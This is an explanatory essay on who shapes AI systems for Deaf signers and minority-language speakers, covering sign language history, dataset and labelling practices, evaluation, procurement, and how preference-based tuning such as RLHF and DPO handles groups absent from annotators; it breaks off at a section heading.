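# Whose preferences count when AI for Deaf signers and minority-language speakers is built without them

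## Sign languages, minority languages and how AI learns from human judgement

Sign languages are natural languages that people produce with the hands, face and body and take in by eye. Companies and universities are building AI systems that turn signing into text, and others that transcribe or converse in spoken languages with few users or little official standing. These systems learn from recordings, labels and judgements that people supply, and often those people do not use the language themselves. In *Systemic Biases in Sign Language AI Research*, Desai, De Meulder and colleagues (2024) reviewed 101 papers and described a field that hearing researchers who do not sign still dominate. All five members of the team are deaf or hard of hearing.

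### Languages in their own right

Sign languages are languages in their own right, not signed versions of the spoken languages around them. Britain and the United States share English, but British Sign Language and American Sign Language (ASL) are unrelated, and a signer of one cannot automatically understand the other. No sign language is universal. Deaf people use a form of international signing at conferences and when travelling, but it has a limited vocabulary, and the United Nations classes it as a pidgin, a simplified contact language.

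Atwell, Bragg and colleagues (2025), in *Nothing about us without us*, put the number of sign languages at over 200, and the United Nations puts it at more than 300, although both take their figure from the World Federation of the Deaf, an umbrella body of 140 national organisations. Only 78 of 193 countries legally recognise a sign language. Each language also varies internally. For example, many Black signers in the United States use a distinct dialect, Black ASL.

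In sign languages, much of the grammar happens at once. While the hands form a sign, raised eyebrows can turn the sentence into a yes/no question, and a headshake can negate it even without a sign for "not". Signers also assign a person or thing to a spot in the space around them, then refer back to it by pointing, looking or moving towards that spot. To add "slowly", a signer will often slow the movement of the verb instead of adding a separate sign. A flat hand can stand for a vehicle, and its path through the air shows the car driving or parking. Mercanoglu Sincan, Pelykh and colleagues (2027), in *Machine Translation for Sign Languages*, give these examples and note that ordinary vocabulary signs may account for less than 60% of what people sign. A program that works from a fixed list of signs, however long, will miss a good deal of what signers express.

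Most sign languages have no written form in common use, so deaf signers often learn to read and write in another language, such as English. *Towards improving the e-learning experience for deaf students* (2019) lists William Stokoe's notation from 1960, SignWriting from the 1970s and the Hamburg notation from the 1980s, but none has become an everyday script. The web text that developers use to train chatbots therefore includes plenty about ASL but almost nothing written in it.

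### Who signs, and who never got the chance

Writers commonly use "deaf" for hearing status and "Deaf" for membership of a signing community with its own culture. Many people are both, and some authors, including Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues, no longer make this distinction. The United Nations, following the federation, counts more than 70 million deaf people, over 80% of whom live in developing countries. Not all of them sign, and some hearing people do, including many children of deaf parents.

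Hearing children usually pick up their language at home, but few deaf signers do. Morgan, Figueroa and de Diego-Lázaro (2026) report in *Language and Cognitive Development in Deaf Children* that between 90 and 95% of deaf and hard-of-hearing infants have hearing parents with no experience of signing. Most signers have therefore had to learn from people outside the family, very often other deaf children at school, which gave schools unusual power over whether a sign language reached the next generation.

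In 1880 an international congress of educators in Milan voted against using signs to teach deaf children. The delegates declared "the incontestable superiority of articulation over signs" by 160 votes to 4, as quoted in Deaf History Europe's *Milan 1880*, and then rejected the use of speech and signs together. A later resolution called for schools to teach each new intake by speech in its own class, and to keep those children "absolutely separated" from older pupils who signed. Schools that followed it stopped older pupils from passing sign language on to new ones.

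Only one or two of the 164 people who attended the Milan convention were deaf, according to the British Deaf History Society. In *The Milan Convention*, the American educator Edward Miner Gallaudet complained that the promoters of speech had "secured every possible advantage to themselves" in arranging the event. He was not neutral, since he favoured keeping signs in schools, but the attendance figures support his complaint.

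The resolutions had wide but uneven effects. In *Editorial*, an introduction to a set of papers on deaf people and the law, the deaf legal scholar Wilks (2026) writes that they led to the systematic exclusion of sign languages from deaf education worldwide and shaped policy for more than a century. In *Through the Hands of Signers*, a collection of conference abstracts from Leiden University, Florence Encrevé describes very strict and widespread application in France, while Corrie Tijsseling finds that the change in Dutch schools was complex and differed between institutions.

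The organisers of a later congress in the same series, held in Vancouver in 2010, rejected the 1880 Milan resolutions and expressed regret for the harm, according to Deaf History Europe. On 11 July 2025, at the congress in Rome, the World Federation of the Deaf and its European and Italian counterparts issued a declaration and called on educators to sign it. In the *Declaration of the 24th International Congress on the Education of the Deaf* (2025), the signatories "fully and unequivocally renounce" the resolutions and affirm that deaf children have a right to their national sign language from birth.

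Humphries, Mathur and colleagues (2024) argue in *An approach designed to fail deaf children and their parents* that most deaf children grow up with speech alone, often with a cochlear implant (a surgically placed hearing device), and that professionals turn to signing only once a child has fallen well behind. The researchers call the result linguistic deprivation, meaning too little exposure to any language, spoken or signed, in the years when the brain most needs it.

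Researchers disagree about how common this now is. Humphries and colleagues rely on a 2013 study for their claim that only a small minority of deaf children acquire speech naturally. Morgan and colleagues report that, since the introduction of early screening and implants, most school-age deaf children score in the average range on standard language tests, and about 30% have lasting difficulties. These claims do not directly contradict each other, since a child can reach an average score without having acquired speech as easily as a hearing child does. Morgan and colleagues also warn that most published studies cover Western children, mainly white and English-speaking. The encouraging result may hold for these children but be a poor guide to outcomes in the countries where most deaf people live.

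Some signers have signed from birth, while others began in their teens or as adults. A deaf person's ease with written English or Portuguese does not indicate how well they sign.

### What minority spoken languages share with this case

Schools suppressed spoken languages too. Teachers in nineteenth-century Wales punished children for speaking Welsh, and well into the twentieth century, residential schools in Canada punished Indigenous children for speaking their own languages. Such languages often have little recorded or written material, and outsiders commonly do much of the technical work on them.

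Even without that history, language models can serve a language poorly just because it is small. Icelandic has a state, schools, newspapers and a long written literature, yet commentators on a recent debate about language models pointed to failures in Icelandic. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), the reply to them, concedes that these are "genuine shortcomings". Languages without a state or a press are at a much greater disadvantage.

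Sign languages also differ from minority spoken languages in ways that matter. A linguist who wants to write down an unwritten spoken language can use the International Phonetic Alphabet, but no ready-made alphabet suits a language that uses several parts of the body at once. A speaker of Welsh or Māori can usually switch to English when a machine or an official fails to understand, while a deaf person who knows English well may still be unable to hear it. Recordings also raise different problems, because signing is harder to separate from the signer's face and body than a transcript is from a voice. Wilks argues that the law treats deaf people mostly as disabled and overlooks other ways of describing them, including as a language minority. Engineering research shows a similar tendency, with 64 of the papers that Desai and colleagues reviewed presenting their work mainly as a way to remove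 communication barriers.

### How developers build a system

Developers of a program that translates signing into written text begin by collecting video. For years the field's standard collection was 11 hours of German television weather forecasts, in which nine interpreters signed what the presenter said, using roughly a thousand different signs. Such recordings are called interpreted data, and most interpreters are hearing. The largest collection that Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues list draws on YouTube and holds 3,207 hours across 25 sign languages. Companies can train on more video. In *Putting sign language AI into users' hands* (2026), Google DeepMind reported training on over 100,000 hours.

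People called annotators then watch the recordings and label what they contain. A common label is the gloss, a written word, usually from a spoken language, that stands for a sign, such as TELEPHONE for the sign meaning telephone. Annotators need rules for glossing because signs and words rarely match one to one. *The In-Car Sign Language Corpus (ICSL)* (2026) describes how ten professional interpreters worked out the conventions for a Brazilian collection of about 127,000 pairs of Portuguese and Brazilian Sign Language texts, covering negation, intensifiers and verbs that change direction. Glosses leave out much of the meaning conveyed by facial expression and the use of space, and many newer systems instead pair each stretch of video directly with a written sentence.

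In training, the program makes a guess for each recording, and a procedure compares the guess with the label. The procedure then adjusts the program's internal numbers to bring the next guess a little closer. After many rounds, the program can handle recordings outside the collection. It never has access to what the signer meant, only to the annotator's label or the subtitle text.

Developers then test the result on a benchmark, a fixed set of inputs with agreed answers and a rule for scoring. *The Visual Iconicity Challenge* (2025) is a small example, with 96 signs from the sign language of the Netherlands. One task is to work out each sign's meaning from its form. The best AI model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, identified 28. Hearing people who knew no sign language identified 40, and a deaf signer of Turkish Sign Language, to whom the Dutch signs were also unfamiliar, identified 57. The model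 identified 47 when given ten answers to choose from. These scores measure how well someone can guess the meaning of unfamiliar signs, not competence in the language, and the deaf baseline is only one person.

Scoring a translation is harder, because a sentence has many good translations. Common automatic measures count how many words and phrases the output shares with a reference text, so a correct paraphrase scores lower. There is no agreed automatic measure for programs that produce signing instead of text, so developers rely on human judges. Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues note that the field has no standard for how well those judges should sign.

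### Tuning on preferences

Chatbots go through a further stage of training. After its first training, a model continues text in the style of the material it learned from, including the harmful or useless parts. To steer it, developers ask annotators to compare outputs. A preference pair is two outputs for the same input, with one marked as better. For example, an annotator might compare two Welsh replies to the same question and choose the first.

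Nobody can compare every possible reply, so developers use the pairs to train a second program, the reward model. It gives any output a score, and from two scores it predicts which output annotators would choose. The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two replies, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Suppose reply A scores 2 and reply B scores 1. The gap is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability that a rater prefers A is 1/1.37, or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%. The probability depends only on the gap, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%.

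Training adjusts the scores to fit the annotators' choices. If annotators picked A in 90 comparisons out of 100, training pushes the gap between the scores towards 2.2, where the formula gives 90%. The finished reward model will also score replies that no annotator has seen, in any language its developers give it.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) into four steps. First, annotators rank outputs. Second, developers combine the rankings where several people judged the same output, for instance by majority. Third, they train a reward model on the combined rankings. Fourth, they tune the chatbot against that model, so that replies with high scores become more likely. Developers normally add a penalty for straying too far from the original chatbot.

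Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the last two steps. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced it as a simpler route that performed as well as existing RLHF methods or better. Its basis is a piece of algebra, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out. Under RLHF with the usual penalty, the ideal chatbot gives each reply a probability proportional to

(the original chatbot's probability for that reply) × exp(r / β)

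where r is the reply's score and β sets the strength of the penalty. One can turn this round and read the score off the probabilities: r equals β times the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, plus a term that is the same for every reply to a given input. That term cancels when one score is subtracted from another, and the Bradley-Terry formula needs nothing but the difference. Developers can therefore tune the chatbot on the preference pairs directly, raising the chosen reply relative to the rejected one, and never build a separate reward model.

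Either way, the annotators' choices are the only evidence about what people prefer. For English, some annotators will almost certainly be ordinary users of the language. For a sign language or a small spoken one, there may be none, and outsiders may also have chosen the recordings, written the labels and judged the results. Whose preferences does such a system follow, and what would it take for it to follow the community's own?

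## The points at which a community can be absent

Six decisions largely settle whose preferences an AI system for a minority language will follow:

1. which problem to solve
2. whose language to record
3. how to label the recordings
4. which existing models to build on
5. who judges the result
6. whether to buy the system, and where to use it

A community is absent from a decision when none of its members could have changed the outcome. Appearing on film or filling in a questionnaire does not count as taking part in the decision. For example, a company may pay a deaf signer to record a thousand sentences. She supplies the language, but if the company's engineers chose the sentences and will write the labels, she had no part in either decision.

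Communities are often present at one point and absent at others. Atwell and colleagues asked 42 people, 33 of them deaf or hard of hearing, what worried them about sign language technology. The top two concerns, with 28 votes each, were that hearing people would make money from it and that few deaf people were leading or contributing. The four researchers who ran the survey and interpreted the answers note that they are all hearing.

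SignGPT, an £8.45 million project to build a model for British Sign Language, is a larger example. De Meulder (2025), a deaf scholar in Utrecht, noted in *Deaf in AI* that all its principal investigators were hearing when the project began. SignGPT has since helped to fund the survey of the field by Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues, whose team has deaf members.

### From 222 papers to 101

Researchers seldom record who had a say in their work, so anyone measuring a community's absence has to infer it from the work's stated purpose, recordings and labels. To do this for recent research on sign language AI, Desai and colleagues searched the computer science section of a preprint server for the term "sign language" between January 2021 and November 2023.

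The search returned 222 papers. Two team members judged each abstract, with a third to break ties, and 137 papers remained. The team then removed 26 unpublished papers from 2021 and 2022 but kept preprints from 2023, because many might still have been under review. After a closer reading they ruled out ten more, which left 101 papers, just over half of them from 2023.

The team considered only systems that take signing as input, such as programs that recognise signs or translate them into text. They left out signing avatars and other systems that produce signing, partly because that work was less developed. They also left out studies devoted wholly to human factors. Researchers probably ask deaf people what they want more often in those studies than in others, so the sample may somewhat understate how often this happens in the field.

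Two people then read each paper and noted its motivation, datasets, labels and any earlier models it built on. The resulting counts are evidence about the first four decisions, but not about who evaluated the systems or who bought them.

### The problem

Desai and colleagues accept that the communication barriers motivating 64 of the papers are real, but object to how researchers describe them. Many researchers blame the lack of a shared language, though deaf and hearing people often have one. Those who make this mistake tend to overlook the methods deaf people already use to deal with hearing people, and so overstate what a new tool would add.

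The reviewers also object to how much of the effort goes into translation. They found only a few projects that studied a sign language for its own sake, for instance by training a model to label the handshapes and movements that make up signs.

But the figure of 64 does not show that deaf people had no part in the choice, since a Deaf-led team could well choose translation. Most of the people Atwell and colleagues surveyed favoured developing sign language technology, and some saw a use for it where no interpreter is available.

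Sensor gloves are a clearer case of a wrongly chosen problem. The gloves register the shape and movement of a signer's hands, and a program converts the readings into written or spoken English. *Cripping AI* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should start from what disabled people know and do, instead of taking able-bodied people as the standard. It grants that the gloves advanced the modelling of sign language. But deaf communities pushed back strongly, because the gloves missed facial expressions and other essential parts of the language. The sensors can also restrict how a person signs.

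Engineers could add a camera for the face, but De Meulder objects that the gloves turn signing into speech or text without turning the hearing person's reply into signs. The deaf person has to wear the equipment so that the hearing person can follow without learning to sign. Atwell and colleagues report that many community members rejected the gloves partly over audism, the belief that hearing people are superior. Making the gloves more accurate would not address that complaint. Tang and colleagues would prefer developers to work on sign language dictionaries and on systems that help hearing people learn to sign. Signers could have told the designers all this before any gloves were built.

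### The recordings

The 101 papers drew on 43 public datasets. Deaf or hard-of-hearing people did all the signing in 16 of these and interpreters did all of it in three, while 11 had a mixture. The makers of 12 did not say who signed. (These figures add up to 42, and the reviewers do not account for the last one.)

When developers do not know who signed, they cannot tell users whose language the system has learned. *Co-creation for Sign Language Processing and Machine Translation* (Lepp, Shterionov and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which researchers recorded 11 hearing people who had learned some ASL signs from a three-hour tutorial, then used the videos to develop and analyse their method. The study's own paper at least disclosed this.

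Deaf signers do not seem well represented in the datasets that researchers use most, though they seem fairly well represented across the datasets as a whole. Of the 60 papers on continuous signing (connected sentences instead of single signs), 41 used the three collections that contain only interpreters. These collections, all from television, include the German weather forecasts and 1,467 hours of BBC programmes.

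Many interpreters learned to sign as adults, and they work live, under time pressure, from someone else's words. De Meulder notes that developers normally train translation systems on pairs of languages, but that it is unusual for one half of each pair to come from simultaneous interpreting. Training on interpreted signing is a problem even on engineering grounds. According to Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues, the signing and the spoken sentence line up only roughly in time and content, so the program learns from many pairs that do not quite match.

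Deaf viewers do not always understand such interpreters either. Tang and colleagues cite a survey of more than 10,000 deaf signers in China in which fewer than 10% could fully understand television interpreting. Hearing interpreters there usually followed Chinese grammar when they signed. Full understanding is a strict standard, and the result may not carry over to Germany or Britain. But Desai and colleagues point to documented cases of Deaf viewers struggling to understand interpreters in broadcasts that developers have used for training.

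A program trained on such material may follow a hearing interpreter better than it follows a Deaf person. Its users would then have to change how they sign, which Desai and colleagues call "linguistic subordination to technology". Deaf people already adjust their signing for interpreters, De Meulder writes, so they would be making the same concession again. The makers of the BBC collection discuss the effects of interpretation at length, but most researchers who use the collection do not mention them.

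Deaf people can be recorded for a dataset and still have limited control over which signs it includes. Two newer collections of single ASL signs, ASL Citizen and Sem-Lex, rely on deaf and hard-of-hearing contributors, although the reviewers question how each project decided who was fluent. In ASL Citizen, contributors copied a model signer, whether or not they would have used the same sign themselves. In Sem-Lex, they could offer their own signs, but the project discarded any that were not on a predetermined list.

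Sem-Lex sought out signers of different races. But dictionaries of ASL have historically favoured the signs of white people, so the collection could include a Black signer and still lose signs from her community. The reviewers do not say how many signs the project discarded. Their criticism extends to ASL Citizen, which two of them had worked on.

### The labels

Half of the papers (51) used glosses, either as the program's output or as an intermediate step. Linguists use glosses too, but each project sets its own conventions, and good practice is to keep each gloss linked to the video. Desai and colleagues found that almost none of the papers in their sample described the gloss system their models were learning to predict.

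WLASL, a widely used collection of 2,000 ASL signs, has labeling errors because its makers merged videos and labels from several websites largely by English spelling. ASL has different signs for "present" meaning a gift and "present" meaning the current time, but WLASL labels both PRESENT. It also gives a single sign two labels, DORM and DORMITORY.

Both errors distort the score. A program that cannot tell the two PRESENT signs apart loses no points. A program that recognises the sign for a dormitory perfectly still has to guess which of two labels is marked correct, and if both are equally common it will be wrong half the time. Someone who knows ASL could spot either error by watching the videos, but an English speaker who reads only the labels would not.

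Such errors can also mislead researchers about their own methods. One team reported in 2023, after testing mainly on collections such as WLASL, that a program recognised signs better when it took account of how close the English glosses were in meaning. Desai and colleagues point out that the gain might reflect something about ASL or come from the program learning to treat DORM and DORMITORY as the same thing. ASL Citizen and Sem-Lex avoid the PRESENT problem by numbering their labels, so that BOW_1 is a hair ornament and BOW_2 is an archery bow.

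Many translation systems in the review first turned signs into glosses and then turned the glosses into sentences, so the second step lacked whatever even a careful gloss left out.

*Sign-Language Datasets at Scale* (Ni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared results across the main benchmarks and found that systems trained directly on written sentences, without glosses, had narrowed the gap in scores with systems that use them. When the sentences are subtitles, a broadcaster has written them to match the speech, and Deaf signers have no more say over them than they had over the glosses. Desai and colleagues had already counted 18 papers that trained on spoken-language translations, and they warned that subtitles may differ from the signing in content or order.

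### The models underneath

Developers usually build on existing tools. In 34 of the papers, they first ran the video through a body-point tracker, a program that represents a person as moving dots that mark the joints and sometimes points on the face. Their makers trained these trackers on footage of actions and gestures, in which the exact position of a finger seldom matters, whereas in signing it can change the word.

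Some developers then discard more. One group recommended a reduced set of dots with no information about facial expression, even for continuous signing. This set leaves out the raised eyebrows that turn a statement into a question, and training on more data reduced in the same way will not restore them.

Developers have a sound reason to use trackers. The dots show no clothing or background, which Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues explain stops a program from fixing on the appearance of the few people in its training videos. Small datasets also lead developers to start with models that others have already trained. Of the 59 papers that used ordinary video or images, 42 started with such a model, and in 24 of those the earlier training had included no signing. A model trained without signing may help little. In earlier tests, programs first trained on a large collection of human actions recognised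 single signs no better than chance.

None of the 101 papers measured the biases that came with a borrowed model. Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues report that most of the best current systems still do not treat facial expression, eyebrow position or head tilt as a separate input.

### The judges

The best count for evaluation comes from Lepp and colleagues, who looked at 111 papers on sign language translation and rated each from −1 to 4 by how much signers had taken part.

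| Level | Part played by signers | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | None, or none that represented the signing community | 83 |
| 0 | Supplied or labelled data only | 13 |
| 1 | Also helped to assess the system | 13 |
| 2 | As level 1, with national deaf associations involved | 2 |
| 3 | Shared in most decisions | 0 |
| 4 | Worked as equals in a mixed team | 0 |

By this count, deaf signers helped to judge the system in about 15 of the 111 papers. The ratings are rougher than the table suggests, because researchers in this field rarely state whether they are deaf or can sign. The ratings also cover older work, since Lepp and colleagues took the papers from two earlier reviews and some go back to the 1990s. Because the levels are not dates, the falling numbers from one level to the next do not support their suggestion that collaboration is growing.

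When no signer judges a system's signing, another program often does. Developers commonly have a second system translate the signing back into text, then compare that text with the original. Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues warn that this can reward signing that is easy for a machine to translate but that people find unnatural. Ni and colleagues found that several such tests used back-translators whose training nobody had fully disclosed. If both programs learned from interpreters, a good score may mean only that they learned the same patterns.

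Ni and colleagues propose a 24-field form for documenting sign language datasets, including who the signers are, but acknowledge that no Deaf signers had reviewed the form.

Including deaf judges would not solve every problem. Tang and colleagues quote De Meulder's observation that many deaf people have coped with poor interpreting all their lives. Such users may treat an avatar's signing as one more style they have to learn to understand. A favourable rating from them could reflect low expectations as much as good signing.

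### The buyers

Hospitals, courts, schools and broadcasters decide which systems deaf people encounter. De Meulder argues that these decisions could weaken linguistic rights even if the technology improves. In much of Europe, and in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States, deaf people have access to interpreting services that developed over more than four decades. Officials tend to regard these services as costly and hard to organise, and some countries are short of interpreters, so an AI tool seems like a cheaper alternative.

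An institution may introduce the tool where little is at stake, such as railway announcements, or only when no interpreter is free. Over time the tool comes to seem normal and spreads to settings where mistakes do real harm, while funding for interpreters runs out. De Meulder uses the term "slippery slope rights" for cases where deaf people reject a measure because of its limitations, but it later passes as acceptable.

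Hospitals' use of interpreters by video link is a precedent. Deaf people objected to it, citing unreliable equipment, lack of trust and loss of privacy, but healthcare providers now consider it acceptable in some medical situations.

The evidence that AI is taking the same path is thinner. De Meulder reports anecdotes from some European countries in which services steered young deaf adults towards speech-to-text apps after the adults had used up their interpreting hours or could not find an interpreter. The article also includes an invented scene, meant as an illustration, in which a court supplies AI translation to a deaf person who had asked for an interpreter. This makes the danger plausible but does not show that rights have already shrunk, or by how much.

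The apps in those anecdotes are ordinary captioning tools, not sign language systems. Even if Deaf people led every sign language project from the choice of problem to the final test, an institution could still give its deaf clients a captioning app that works only for those who read the majority language easily.

The European Accessibility Act, which applies from June 2025, requires broadcasters and other bodies to make their services accessible. De Meulder observes that people often cite this duty and the shortage of interpreters to justify developing signing avatars for live television, whatever deaf viewers would prefer.

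Deaf people disagree about interpreters. De Meulder recounts a conversation with a deaf acquaintance who hoped that AI "might finally free us from this system". Working with interpreters takes effort and means letting a stranger into private conversations, so a well-educated person with a good phone may reasonably choose an AI app instead. But if enough people like that stop booking interpreters, officials have a reason to cut a service that others depend on. De Meulder therefore treats access as something deaf people hold collectively, which one person's choice can damage for the rest.

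The argument is weaker where there is no interpreter to replace. Some respondents in Atwell and colleagues' study feared for interpreters' jobs, while others wanted the technology because they had no interpreters. Whether a tool increases or reduces a person's access depends on what they would have had without it.

Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues accept AI for transport announcements and pre-recorded information if deaf experts check the quality, but say it never adequately replaces an interpreter in healthcare consultations, legal interviews or immigration hearings. They want these limits written into procurement guidance, since buyers can ignore a developer's good intentions.

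### Does it matter who leads the research?

Desai and colleagues infer that the patterns they found probably come from who does the research, mostly hearing people who do not sign, and they call for Deaf leadership of the field. Their review shows that the patterns are common and that many researchers use data unsuited to the people they say they want to help. It cannot establish the cause, because the team did not sort the papers by whether deaf people had led them and so had no comparison group. If the few Deaf-led teams had used the same weather forecasts and glosses, the totals would have looked much the same. De Meulder's article is not independent support, since De Meulder was one of the five reviewers and relies on the review for this point.

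Scarce data explains part of what they found. Developers of text translation can often train on tens or hundreds of millions of sentence pairs, while the largest sign language collection has about two million sentences. Labelling requires people who know both languages well. A team with little money will use whatever data exists, much of which comes from television.

Scarcity is only part of the explanation. Linguists built a corpus of German Sign Language with 50 hours of conversation from 330 signers, annotated in detail. Its third release came out in 2020, just before the period of the review. It was better material than the weather forecasts that remained the standard benchmark, and more than four times the size. Ni and colleagues say the weather collection succeeded because anyone can download it, in a tidy format with glosses already matched to sentences. Researchers also have to use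 the same benchmark as earlier studies if they want to compare results.

Desai and colleagues also blame this kind of convenience. They further claim that hearing researchers who do not sign will accept shortcuts that a signer would not. This explains some of their findings better than a shortage of data does. For example, stating who signed in a dataset or that the interpreters were hearing takes only a sentence, and researchers can write it even when they lack video.

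Other findings count against it. Deaf researchers helped make ASL Citizen, but the project still asked contributors to copy a sign instead of giving their own. A program learns a sign more easily from many similar examples, whoever is in charge. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that clean data and natural language also conflict in other areas of machine learning.

They also cite Carl Börstell, who found basic ableist terms in as many as 12% of papers on sign language computing, about twice the rate in linguistics. De Meulder says linguistics has also had too few deaf researchers, so the difference may have more to do with whether researchers know about sign languages than with whether they are deaf. The comparison covers wording, not datasets, and is only weak evidence.

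None of the later surveys repeats the 2024 count on newer papers. Ni and colleagues examined 120 datasets in 35 sign languages and found that dataset makers still rarely report details such as the signers' backgrounds. Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues report that most large-scale data still consists of broadcast interpreting. Both practices have therefore continued after the period Desai and colleagues studied, but nobody has measured whether they have become more or less common.

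A better test would compare Deaf-led and hearing-led projects of similar date, budget and purpose, and check whether they differ in the data they choose and in what they disclose about it. It may be hard to find enough Deaf-led projects for this comparison. Lepp and colleagues rated 111 papers, and most of the decisions were not shared with signers in any paper.

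## What a preference model learns about people it never asked

Suppose a team wants to use human preferences to tune a program that translates American Sign Language into English. The team hires annotators from an ordinary crowdwork site, and none of them sign. In one recording, a patient shakes her head to say that she did not take her medicine. Translation A is smooth English but leaves out the "not", while translation B is stiff but correct. In this invented example, 80% of people who do not sign prefer A, compared with 10% of signers.

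### Preferences that leave no trace in the data

To measure how well a set of scores fits the annotators' choices, one multiplies together the probabilities that the Bradley-Terry formula gives to each choice. The result is called the likelihood. If signers and non-signers may have different scores, the likelihood has two parts:

likelihood = (product over non-signers' choices) × (product over signers' choices)

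When no annotator signs, the second product is empty and equals 1, whatever scores we assume for signers. Assuming that signers love translation A fits the data exactly as well as assuming that they hate it, so their scores are what statisticians call unidentified. Another million choices from non-signers would not help, because they would all go into the first product.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give sufficient conditions for recovering preferences from this kind of data. One condition, overlap, requires every kind of person to have some chance of judging every possible comparison. Nobody can meet it literally because there are too many possible sentences, so they offer a weaker version, which assumes that people's preferences depend only on a limited set of features, such as length, tone and accuracy. A reward model can then handle a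 new sentence if the data covers the relevant combinations of features.

That helps with new sentences but not with new kinds of people, who may weigh the same features differently. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who are more likely than untrained users to like detailed answers full of jargon. Developers who apply non-signers' scores to signers have to assume that the two groups want the same things, and they cannot test that assumption with their data.

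The data does support a weaker conclusion. Suppose half of the program's eventual users are signers. If every signer preferred A, 90% of users would prefer it, and if none did, 40% would. The true figure lies between these two, so the developers cannot tell which translation most users would choose. Among signers alone, the share who prefer A could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

### The model gives a score anyway

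A reward model scores text even when its intended readers are people the developers left out, and the score does not show whether anyone like those readers supplied data.

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested how reward models handle African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and sound patterns. They took 1,843 prompts from a standard test, each with a preferred and a rejected reply, and rewrote them using rules that speakers of the variety had checked. All 17 models then picked the preferred reply less often, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. For a request in mainstream English for a partner's phone PIN, one model ranked a refusal above a reply that gave the number away, but it reversed that ranking when the request was in African American Language.

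All 17 models also scored the rewritten replies lower than the originals. Awkward rewriting may partly explain this, because the models differed on pairs of texts written by people. Six favoured the mainstream version, nine favoured the African American Language version, and two showed no clear difference.

The test also kept the original labels, so it can show that a model's choices change with the dialect, but not whether speakers of African American Language would have preferred the same replies. Because developers disclose little about their annotators, the study also cannot show that a lack of these speakers among them caused the drop.

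*Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) reports that reward models matched the opinions of several demographic groups poorly on controversial topics. Prompting the finished models to favour a target group's views was not enough to fix the problem.

### Adding signers, and counting them more than once

Now let a share s of the annotators be signers. Translation A wins 0.8 × (1 − s) + 0.1 × s of the comparisons, which simplifies to 0.8 − 0.7s. The gap between the two scores is the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's wins to its losses.

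| Signers among annotators | A wins | Score of A minus score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 5% | 76.5% | 1.18 |
| 20% | 66% | 0.66 |
| about 43% | 50% | 0 |
| 50% | 45% | −0.20 |
| 100% | 10% | −2.20 |

Hiring a few signers narrows the gap but may hardly change what users see. In the ideal case, tuning multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(gap / β), where β sets the penalty for straying from the original program. If β is 0.1, the odds are multiplied by about a million with no signers and by about 130,000 when signers are 5% of the annotators. Real training stops short of that ideal, but unless the original program very strongly favored B, the tuned program will keep producing the translation without the "not" until signers make up about 43% of the annotators.

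Survey researchers usually correct for an underrepresented group by giving each of its members more weight. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, compare building a preference dataset to running a survey. They recommend recruiting by quota and recording annotators' backgrounds, so that developers can apply such weights afterwards. If five annotators in 100 sign, counting each of them 19 times gives signers half the total weight, and B wins on average. That result is unreliable because it depends heavily on five people, though it does reflect some signers' preferences. If none of the 100 sign, weighting can't correct the gap because there are no signers' responses to weight.

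It is also unclear what the 80% figure measures. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that the usual method assumes each annotator has a preference and that the task captures it. The paper argues that people sometimes answer without having a preference. The non-signers in the example may well have real preferences about English style, but they have no basis for judging which translation is more faithful. They still have to choose, and the reward model treats their choice as a judgment of the whole translation.

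### How pooled data settles disagreements

Developers usually pool everyone's choices without recording who made them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is not among the model's inputs, such as whether an annotator signs. The paper proves that a reward model trained on pooled choices ranks outputs by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of wins against the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all the outputs, and a model flexible enough to represent any set of scores, conditions that real projects only approximate.

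With two translations, the Borda winner is the majority's choice, but adding a third can change the result. Suppose translation C is garbled but keeps the "not", and 60% of annotators are non-signers who all rank the translations A, B, C. The other 40% are signers, who all rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C, for an average of 60%. B wins only 40% against A but every comparison with C, for an average of 70%. B therefore gets the highest score, although most annotators prefer A to B. Pooling can work in a minority's favour, but only if the minority votes, because without the signers A wins every comparison.

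Borda count does not account for how much each person has at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, US government aid for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grants less. Most users gain a little, while poorer students lose information they need to work out how to afford college. The stakes are also unequal in the medicine example, where stiff English briefly irritates a reader but a missing "not" could harm the patient.

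Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, even with unlimited data, no method can always work out from comparisons alone which output has the highest average benefit. They also found that the ranking does match average benefit if disagreement is the same kind of random noise for every output. That condition fails when people disagree mainly about particular outputs, such as translations with an error that only signers can see. Measuring strength of feeling directly would carry its own risk, because they warn that a system that caters to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

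They also propose detecting hidden disagreement by having the model give each output a range of scores instead of one. They tested this on a dataset in which annotators had judged half the pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. In one version of the method, the outputs accounted for 53% of the variation in scores when the model learned from both halves together, compared with 89% and 77% when it learned from each half separately. The lower figure correctly indicated that the data mixed two standards. But the method works only if both standards are in the data. If every annotator is a non-signer, a translation that signers would reject can look uncontroversial.

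### Methods that give each group its own scores

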